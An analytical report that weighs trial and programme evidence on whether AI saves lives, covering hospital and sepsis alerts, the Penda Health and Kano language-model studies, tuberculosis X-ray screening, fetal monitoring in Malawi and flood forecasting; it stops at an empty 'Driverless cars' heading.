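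A 36 percent reduction would be a surprisingly large effect for a coloured icon, and there are reasons to doubt it. Intensive care units, where more patients die, made up 12 of the 37 comparison units but only 9 of the 37 CONCERN units, so the result relies on statistical adjustment. The researchers also counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event in their analysis. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25 percent more common with CONCERN. Any deaths after such transfers would not have been counted, which could have made CONCERN look more protective than it was.

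Pooled results from other trials show no clear benefit. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials, not including CONCERN, with 13,716 observations of mortality. For alerts based on predictive models, including machine learning, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under usual care, with a 95 percent range from 0.61 to 2.31. For alerts based on fixed rules, the figure was 0.91, with an even wider range. These results are compatible with a large benefit or serious harm, and Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in them. They also cite a correction to the CONCERN paper. The ratio for length of stay was 0.91 in the preprint and is 0.96 after the correction, so the estimated reduction is less than half as large as first reported.

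Yin and colleagues point out that an accurate alert may not help if it arrives after staff have noticed the problem, if nobody is responsible for responding, or if it does not change a doctor's decision. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of 11 prospective trials of AI-read ECGs, likewise warns that high accuracy does not in itself lead to better outcomes.

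Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems a good target for alerts because early antibiotics save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. Evidence on deaths is mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* covers a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues in which mortality fell and one by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

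*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with alerts, but it describes this as an association, so the alerts may not have caused the difference. Verma and colleagues found that fewer patients died after another hospital system was introduced, but when they compared the change with the trend in a control group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

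### Whether trials need to count deaths

Most trials of medical AI measure something other than deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In colonoscopy, software highlights growths on live video of the bowel, and trials usually measure how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A recent trial, summarised by Boateng and Duong (2026), used AI-read ECGs to look for undiagnosed cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, and measured how many cases doctors detected.

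Companies and outside experts disagree about whether cancer screening trials need to measure deaths. GRAIL sells a blood test that screens for many cancers at once and says it used AI to develop it. The company argues in *An Assault On Cancer Screening Will Not Win The War on Cancer* that requiring trials to count deaths from all causes is unrealistic, and that countries began screening for breast, cervical and colon cancer years before mortality studies were complete. GRAIL's own trial, NHS-Galleri, failed to show a significant drop in late-stage cancers, its main outcome. In response to GRAIL's claims about the trial, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that even a real shift towards earlier diagnosis may not reliably indicate that screening reduces deaths.

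How practical it is for a trial to count deaths depends on how quickly patients die. In the Taiwanese ECG trial, about 4 percent of patients died within three months, so 16,000 patients were enough to detect a difference. Breast cancer kills a far smaller share of the women who attend screening, and over many years. Researchers can reasonably demand mortality results for hospital alerts while accepting surrogate outcomes for screening, provided that nobody uses those outcomes to estimate lives saved without further evidence.

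The exact share of trials that measure patients' health is hard to determine, partly because reviews define outcomes differently. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 of them, or 74 percent, as positive. But they count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, alongside symptoms and deaths, so a trial can be positive without showing that anyone became healthier. Their review also goes beyond narrow AI for doctors, as it includes 22 trials of chatbots and other adaptive systems, many of which coach patients with long-term conditions. In addition, 12 of the 54 trials compared AI with no treatment or a waiting list.

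### Where the trials took place

The United States hosted 17 of the 54 trials, China 8, South Korea 5, and Spain and Canada 4 each. Apart from China, Egypt is the only low- or middle-income country that Ceccarelli and colleagues name, and they name none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Yet Kruk and colleagues estimated that 15.6 million avoidable deaths occur each year in low- and middle-income countries. The causes include childhood infections and complications of birth, which few AI trials have addressed.

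Tuberculosis is an exception, because software can read a chest X-ray in a clinic that has no radiologist. In the PROSPECT trial in Malawi, published in 2021, MacPherson and colleagues randomised about 1,500 adults who had come to a clinic with a cough. Among those who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was 1 day for people offered a computer-read X-ray and an HIV test, compared with 11 days under usual care. The HIV test may have contributed to the difference, and too few participants had tuberculosis for the trial to measure an effect on deaths.

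Results from rich countries may not carry over to poorer ones, because a randomised trial measures the effect of an AI system together with the care that follows. In Taiwan, an alert could save a patient because the hospital had a doctor to read it and an intensive care bed. Detecting a heart attack 14 minutes sooner helps only if a team is available to reopen the artery. In a hospital without these resources, the same software could be just as accurate without saving any lives.

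The benefit could also be larger in poorer countries. MASAI compared AI with readings by two radiologists, and most of the radiologists in the trial were experienced. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, cautioning that the results may not apply to other health systems, machines or levels of experience. In a clinic where nobody can read a mammogram, the alternative to AI is no reading at all, so AI could improve care more. But the women whose cancers it found would still need a biopsy, surgery and drugs, and better mammogram reading cannot help the many cancer patients who never reach care.

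## Trials of general language models as advisers to health workers

A health worker in a primary care clinic may see a baby with a fever, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in the same hour. One general model can check the whole consultation in each case, while a system built to read mammograms does only that task. Primary care is therefore the part of medicine where breadth should be most likely to help.

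The largest tests of this idea took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then intern for a year. Penda had already tried a narrow system without AI, which used decision trees in the electronic records to remind staff of national guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to the guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent. Penda made other improvements at the same time, so the software's contribution is unclear. Officers still took incomplete histories and missed diagnoses, often in situations that no decision tree covered.

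### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda built AI Consult to fill those gaps, using OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the text to the model with a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer still makes every decision, so the general model is used as a tool.

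Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians graded the written records of 5,666 of them without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The graders had high standards, and the published figures imply that they found diagnostic errors in about 35 percent of visits without AI Consult and 29 percent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 percent and 49 percent.

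The tool had little measurable effect until managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached its staff, appointed champions in each clinic and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from over 35 percent to 20 percent. The later results therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the management campaign.

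OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees helped analyse it. Pairs of physicians who graded the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40 percent of patients.

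### The randomised trial of patients' outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Its main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

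In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with AI Consult, after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
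| Better-rated diagnosis in the notes | graded on a scale | graded on a scale | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Better-rated treatment plan in the notes | graded on a scale | graded on a scale | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The raw figures for treatment failure are slightly worse with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds are 23 percent lower. The most likely reason is that Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, which by chance left the two groups of patients spread very unevenly across clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI Consult and only 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. If patients at some clinics were sicker, or reported more problems by phone, the raw figures would partly reflect differences between clinics.

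Suppose that treatment fails for 1 percent of patients at clinic A and 4 percent at clinic B, and that AI cuts both rates by a fifth. Officers without AI see 3,000 patients at A and 1,000 at B, and have 30 + 40 = 70 failures, or 1.8 percent. Officers with AI see 1,000 at A and 3,000 at B, and have 8 + 96 = 104 failures, or 2.6 percent. The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

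The adjusted figure is fairer because it compares officers within the same clinics. The estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the confidence interval includes zero effect, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more.

### How large a conclusive trial would have to be

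Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. With the same allowance for patients who share an officer, a trial would need about 40,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of confirming a 23 percent reduction. If treatment failures fell by only 13 percent, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, it would need about 130,000. Bilal Mateen, a senior author on the trial, gives a similar figure of 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

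Six patients died during the trial, or about 1 in 1,600. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in that death rate would require more than a million patients, even before adjusting for patients who saw the same officer.

A benefit too small for any affordable trial to detect could still be worthwhile. The model cost $0.04 per patient. If it prevented one in ten deaths, at the trial's death rate, the fees would come to about $650 per life saved, compared with the few thousand dollars GiveWell estimates for its best programmes. Training staff, maintaining the software and keeping electronic records would add to this cost. Nobody has shown that the tool prevents any deaths, but the trial's uncertain result is no reason to dismiss it.

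### Why better notes did not clearly lead to better outcomes

Most errors that physicians see in a record do no visible harm within two weeks. Graders in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while only 2 percent of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without treatment. A child with a cold, for example, recovers even if the officer prescribes a needless antibiotic.

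Officers also disregarded much of the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did, because officers could copy text from AI Consult into the record that the panel graded. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific decisions they examined. Officers with the tool did not diagnose more high blood pressure, start more patients on treatment for it, or choose antibiotics correctly more often. They did spend $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the cost of the model. Of these decisions, those about high blood pressure matter most for preventing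 deaths, but treatment prevents heart attacks and strokes over years, so a 14-day trial would have missed the benefit even if treatment had improved.

Some features of the trial could have hidden a real effect. Penda already audits its officers and gives them feedback, so the tool had less to correct than it might elsewhere. Officers in both groups shared clinics and could swap advice. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have used AI Consult for weeks beforehand. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult's users learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and officers could have kept those habits after losing the tool.

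Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, gave NPR an example of a case where the tool could save a life. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, which Njeri took for a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, and Njeri then heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. Such cases are too rare to affect the results of a trial of 10,000 patients. This one also doesn't show the value of a general system, since a simple rule that flags a fast pulse might have caught it.

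### A second opinion in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice in Kano, northern Nigeria, without relying on written records alone (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). They studied 660 patient visits at two private clinics between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who train for three years, mainly in prevention and basic care.

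Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan without AI. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Next, the patient saw a physician, who examined them independently and provided the actual treatment. By the following day, the physician had graded both versions of the health worker's plan in random order, without knowing which was which. Staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them.

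This paired design compares two plans for the same patient, so an uneven mix of clinics, which complicated the Kenyan trial, cannot affect the comparison. But nobody received the care in the health workers' plans, so the study could not measure whether patients recovered faster.

In response to the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, their diagnoses for 41 percent and their test orders for 33 percent. After 95 percent of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

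The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. They found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell from 38 to 36 percent, while tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The advice may have removed some of the most harmful plans, which would matter most for preventing deaths, but the evidence was weak and not statistically significant.

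Laboratory results showed no clear gain either. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, but they rarely chose the right patients to test. Of 49 patients with anaemia, health workers ordered a test for 4 before the advice and 5 after it. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions barely changed.

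Much of the problem was the advice. The model suggested almost four changes to each patient's plan. About 53 percent of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35 percent would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37 percent of the helpful suggestions and 34 percent of the unhelpful ones, so requiring a person's approval at each step, which is supposed to make tool AI safer, did little to separate good advice from bad.

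The model also had to rely on what the health worker had noticed. Abaluck and colleagues later gave the model physicians' descriptions of symptoms and signs in the same patients. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

### What graders cannot see in written notes

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to grade the plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes. These physicians found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had seen the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not significant.

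A grader who works from notes can check whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms, but may have no way of knowing that the health worker never asked about a symptom or never felt a swollen abdomen. A language model has the same limitation and is also good at making a record complete and consistent, so this method of grading may favour it. Korom and colleagues based their main results on written notes, as Agweyu and colleagues did for their findings on diagnosis and treatment plans. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult would avert about 29,000 treatment errors a year at Penda, but this estimate reflects how much better the records look and cannot be converted into a number of patients helped.

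But the on-site physicians were not always right. Most of their disagreement with the academic physicians concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model encouraged health workers to treat the condition, even though its instructions described it as a low priority. The academic physicians saw this as a large benefit, while the on-site physicians may have thought it irrelevant to why the patient had come, or doubted that the patient would keep taking the pills. Cardiovascular disease causes a third of treatable deaths in poorer countries, so the academic physicians may have judged the effect on lives saved more accurately. The on-site physicians also ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the health workers had without AI.

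### Newer models and direct use by patients

The results from both countries come from models that are now old. Penda used GPT-4o. For the Kano study, the AEA RCT Registry lists OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, but *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) names GPT-4. A newer model would probably have made fewer of the unhelpful suggestions seen in Kano. It might have made less difference in Kenya, where the panel already approved of 92 percent of the advice in red alerts and the officers often did not follow it.

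*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists studies in which leading models matched or beat clinicians at selected diagnostic and treatment decisions. Most used simulated patients or written cases, in which somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. A review of 83 studies, cited in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but AI did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers rated 76 percent of the studies at high risk of bias.

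A model that talks to patients directly can ask its own questions instead of relying on a health worker's notes. Google tried this with its AMIE system, which took medical histories from 98 patients at a primary care clinic. Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3 percent. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients did better than with a physician alone.

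Patients who use a chatbot without supervision may not tell it important details. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. This study, too, used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details.

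Evidence of a health benefit is stronger for psychological therapy, where conversation is the treatment. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues in which symptoms fell more among people using a therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. That comparison is relevant to people who have no therapist, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

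### General models against specialised ones

Many clinics have no specialised system to compare with a general model. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that they tested a general model "out of the box" because many front-line health workers keep no medical records, which leaves no data for training a specialised one. These workers can use a general model immediately. This is the best practical argument for general models in poor countries, although the Kano results suggest that a model that can comment on every case does not necessarily improve care in every case.

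Many specialised products are less narrow than they sound. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer physicians' questions, are built on language models and cover most of medicine. Comparing them with ChatGPT or Claude tests how much customisation helps, but provides little evidence about whether narrow AI could replace general AI.

Two comparisons of these products reached opposite conclusions. One of them, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), found that general models did better than both products. A later version in Nature Medicine, described in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and reached the same conclusion. The questions came from standard tests, and a panel of AI models graded the answers.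 Peer reviewers objected that the general models may have been trained on the test answers. The researchers then added questions from real clinicians but released only a sample of them. UpToDate told Spichak (2026) that the work was too limited to show much about real care.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues instead asked 149 practising physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 main questions came from physicians at work. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

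This is better evidence about what physicians find useful, but the study's design favours OpenEvidence in some ways. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the graders had accounts with it. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among graders without accounts and on questions from an outside test. Feng and colleagues also had AI models grade the answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which casts doubt on the AI grading in the other study. But the AI graders generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, so the choice of grader probably does not fully explain why the two studies conflict. Neither study measured whether patients benefited.

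*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and general AI more closely. It describes a specialised system that gives a probability for every option at each step. When choosing among 12 diseases for 546 emergency admissions, this system was right 86.5 percent of the time and took about two seconds. Agents based on language models were right in 86.1 to 91.7 percent of cases but took more than 90 seconds. The best of them would have diagnosed about 28 more patients correctly than the specialised system. General models have thus roughly matched or exceeded a specialised system's accuracy even on a fixed list of diseases, though the specialised system is faster and its reasoning is easier to check.

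General models have the clearest advantage in work that narrow systems cannot do, such as reviewing a whole consultation or answering an unexpected question. The trial evidence for reading mammograms and ECGs still comes from narrow systems. MASAI and the Taiwanese ECG trials all used purpose-built software, and no trial of similar size appears to have tested a general model instead.

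## Narrow systems in routine use

Governments, hospitals and companies already use several narrow AI systems outside trials, and some reach millions of people. Records from these programmes often show who benefits and who drops out better than trials do, but they seldom include a randomly chosen comparison group, so they are worse for estimating how many lives the AI saved.

A prediction saves a life only if the system reaches the person at risk, the prediction is right, somebody acts on it in time, and the action works.

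### Computer-read X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *WHO: Funding cuts threaten global progress against TB* (2026). Antibiotics cure most patients, but many people never learn that they are ill. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that more than 40 percent of people with confirmed tuberculosis in India's national survey did not report the usual symptoms. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease in such people. Software scores each X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. The Global Fund, the main international financier of tuberculosis programmes, has extended this narrow tool to over 20 countries, according to its *2026 Results Report* (2026).

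*Impact of the use of the ultra-portable digital x-ray with CAD4TB* (Alege, Useni and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest records. It covers a programme in Nigeria from January to September 2022, in which teams of two took ten portable X-ray machines to slums, villages, prisons and camps in eight states. The last row of the table is an estimate based on drop-out rates from a similar programme in Pakistan.

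| Step | People | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Had an X-ray and answered questions about symptoms | 94,694 | |
| Had a high AI score or symptoms | 10,236 | 10.8% |
| Had a laboratory test | 9,982 | 97.5% |
| Received a diagnosis of tuberculosis | 2,481 | 24.9% |
| Started treatment | 2,414 | 97.3% |
| Stayed in treatment (estimate) | about 2,020 | 84% |

The Pakistani figures come from *Treatment outcomes of individuals with tuberculosis* (Zaidi, Horton and Esmail, 2026), a study of a programme that screened just over a million people and treated 7,381. Clinics lost track of 13.2 percent of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and 18.3 percent of the others. If Nigeria had the same loss rates, more people dropped out during treatment than at the two previous drop-out points combined.

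Clinicians made about 59 percent of the Nigerian diagnoses from the X-ray, symptoms and history, without laboratory confirmation. Some of these patients had early disease that the test missed, but others probably took months of antibiotics for an illness they did not have. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB*, a study of mobile screening in Nigeria, gives some idea of the proportions. It followed up 173 people who had very high AI scores but negative tests, and identified tuberculosis in 11 of them within about a year. Many of the others could not produce a sample for a second test, so the true number may be higher.

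The number of deaths averted depends on how many patients would otherwise have gone untreated. *Importance of confirmatory test characteristics in optimizing community-based screening for tuberculosis* simulates a population of 500,000 people, about 8,000 of whom have the disease. Screening some 150,000 people raises the number treated from 3,391 to 3,927 and cuts deaths from 1,136 to 996, or about one death averted for every four extra people treated. At that rate, the programme in Nigeria averted about 300 deaths if half of the 2,414 people treated there had tuberculosis and would otherwise have gone without treatment, and about 60 if only a tenth did.

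The same model gives a rough test of value for money. The Global Fund spent over $193 million on AI-enabled tuberculosis screening between 2021 and 2025, according to EECA Platform's *Global Fund 2025 Results Report*. At the earlier benchmark of $5,000 a life for the best health charities, that money would save about 39,000 people. At the model's rate of one death averted per 1,070 people screened, saving that many would take about 41 million screenings, and more once the cost of staff, tests and drugs is included. Programmes that find as many patients per X-ray as Nigeria's did would need far fewer screenings.

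### What the software adds, and where patients drop out

Some of the benefit of AI screening comes from the X-rays and the outreach, which don't require AI. Where there are enough radiologists, AI mainly saves their time. *Impact of active case finding for tuberculosis with mass chest X-ray screening* reports that Glasgow X-rayed its residents en masse in 1957, without computers, and recorded cases of lung tuberculosis rose to 1.95 times the expected level. In *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam*, Vo, Codlin and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent programme in which radiologists read the X-rays of 1.4 million patients, and over 25,000 people with suspicious X-rays began care.

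In a tuberculosis screening programme in Nagpur, India, radiologists and software independently read the same chest X-rays. Vijayan, Jondhale and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for the software's maker, report in *Implementing a chest X-ray artificial intelligence tool to enhance tuberculosis screening* that 213 of the people with suspicious X-rays turned out to have tuberculosis. The radiologists had identified 184 of them and the software 205. The software therefore added 29 patients to those the radiologists found, and in a clinic without a radiologist it might have found nearly all 213.

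The Nagpur programme lost far more patients at the next step. Of 2,303 people with suspicious X-rays, only 1,187 gave sputum. If tuberculosis was as common among the other 1,116, the programme missed about 200 patients, roughly seven times the 29 that AI added. The people who gave no sputum may have been less ill, but even a quarter of 200 would exceed 29.

Other programmes did much better at this step. In Delhi's slums, health workers collected sputum at the screening site, and 92 percent of the people with suspicious X-rays completed the test. In Viet Nam the figure was 79 percent overall but only 62 percent among people without symptoms, the group for whom X-ray screening offers the most. Delhi's larger gap was in how few people were screened. The Pioneer reports that 168,568 people had X-rays, in slums with a population of about 1.83 million, which is fewer than one resident in ten.

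Patients can also be lost between diagnosis and treatment, which a more accurate X-ray reader would not prevent. *Gaps in HIV testing among people with presumptive TB in Mozambique* describes a community programme that did not use AI, in which 14.6 percent of diagnosed patients never started treatment, largely because they could not get results the same day. In Nigeria, where the average time from screening to treatment was four days, fewer than 3 percent were lost at this stage.

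### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Many programmes judge their success by comparing results before and after introducing AI. At three sites in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, for example, the number of recorded tuberculosis patients rose from 96 in one eight-month period to 173 in the same months a year later. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* cautions that this comparison cannot show whether AI caused the rise.

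Programmes rarely change only one thing. In Nagpur, laboratory-confirmed cases rose by 50 percent, but the programme had also replaced microscope examination of sputum with a more sensitive molecular test, paid for X-rays, and recruited local healers to refer patients. Any of these changes could have raised the number of confirmed cases without AI.

Whether a programme appears effective also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Comparing Additionality of Tuberculosis Cases Using GeneXpert or Smear-Based Active TB Case-Finding* evaluated a programme in Nepal that screened people to find more cases, without using AI. In districts that used microscopes, recorded cases fell by 0.5 percent compared with the earlier period. But cases there had already been declining, and the final count was 12 percent higher than expected from the previous three-year trend.

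Chance adds another bias, because managers often act after an unusually bad period. Suppose a hospital averages 30 newborn deaths every six months but by chance has 40 in one period. Alarmed managers install a new system, and the next count is 30. Deaths have fallen by a quarter even though the system did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Hospitals with disappointing results are also less likely to publish them.

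National trends are also hard to interpret. India's tuberculosis mortality fell by 38 percent between 2015 and 2025, compared with 35 percent worldwide, according to Open Magazine's *India's TB Mortality Fell 38%. How Far Is It From Ending TB?* (2026). In Africa, deaths halved over the same decade. India has screened over 280 million people in its current campaign, as Bajeli-Datt (2026) reports in *Union Health Minister urges ministries to mobilise youth, defence personnel*, but most of India's decline in deaths came before AI could have made much difference.

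### Fetal monitoring in Malawi

The most dramatic result from a deployed system comes from a maternity hospital in Lilongwe, Malawi, where AI software called PeriWatch Vigilance analyses a baby's heart rate during labour and alerts staff to signs of distress. About 1.9 million babies were stillborn worldwide in 2019, over 40 percent of them during labour. The 60 million deaths in the global burden figures exclude stillbirths because they count only people born alive.

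*Can artificial intelligence-augmented fetal monitoring prevent intrapartum stillbirth and neonatal death* (Chiweza, Iwuh and colleagues, 2022) compared the six months before the hospital introduced the system with the six months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 3,843 | 4,083 |
| Stillbirths during labour | 15 | 1 |
| Early newborn deaths | 29 | 7 |
| Caesareans | 403 (10.5%) | 514 (12.6%) |

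Total deaths fell from 44 to 8, the 82 percent reduction that news reports often quote. Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop this large, but other things changed too. The hospital trained its staff to recognise abnormal heart rates and gave them rules for when to call a senior doctor. Obstetricians were available around the clock to interpret the alerts, which is rare in Malawi. Chiweza and colleagues warn that selection and the staff's expectations may have biased the results, and call for a prospective trial. The software's manufacturer provided the system and technical support.

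Another reason for caution is that only four of the hospital's nine labour rooms had the AI monitors. If high-risk births were spread evenly across the rooms, the monitors covered about 44 percent of them. In that case, even perfect monitoring could not have cut deaths by 82 percent, and much of the fall must have had other causes. However, staff may have sent the riskiest births to the monitored rooms, which would raise the possible benefit.

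Monitoring may also help without AI. Hiroshima University describes a study at four Tanzanian health facilities in which a wireless heart-rate monitor more than halved the risk of stillbirth and newborn death. *Impact of the Saving Mothers, Giving Life Approach* reports that deaths around birth in health facilities fell by 36 percent in Uganda and 26 percent in Zambia during a broader programme to improve maternity care. These results also come from before-and-after data, or from comparisons that may have the same weaknesses.

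A randomised trial in Malawi found a much smaller effect from better care. Newborn deaths were 22 percent lower in areas with both women's groups and a programme to improve health centres, according to *Effects of quality improvement in health facilities and community mobilization*. AI monitoring might reduce deaths by more, since it covers the hours when babies are in most danger. But 82 percent is too optimistic for other hospitals, especially because this one could begin 95 percent of its caesareans within 30 minutes of the decision.

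### Flood and monsoon forecasts

Outside medicine, narrow AI can warn people before a disaster. Google's flood model uses records from many rivers to learn how rivers respond to rain, then predicts floods on rivers that have no gauges. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) found that the model's five-day forecasts were about as reliable as a leading conventional system's same-day estimates. By late 2024 Google's forecasts covered areas in 100 countries where about 700 million people live.

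People in a covered area must also receive the warning, believe it, and have somewhere to go. Bangladesh greatly reduced cyclone deaths using conventional forecasts. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there, while one of similar strength in 2007 killed about 3,400, after the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. Sending people money before a disaster can also help. Before a flood in 2020, the World Food Programme sent Bangladeshi families about $53 each, and Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

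Better flood forecasts probably cannot prevent a large share of the world's deaths, because floods killed about 5,000 people a year between 2000 and 2019, not counting later deaths from disease or hunger. The larger benefit of better forecasts may be to protect homes, livestock and income.

Narrow systems also forecast the monsoon. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based predictions of when the rains would arrive. A randomised trial by Burlig and colleagues in the state of Telangana, which used an earlier forecasting method, suggests that farmers act on such messages. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent more on seeds and other inputs. The trial measured farming decisions and income, not deaths.

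### Driverless cars

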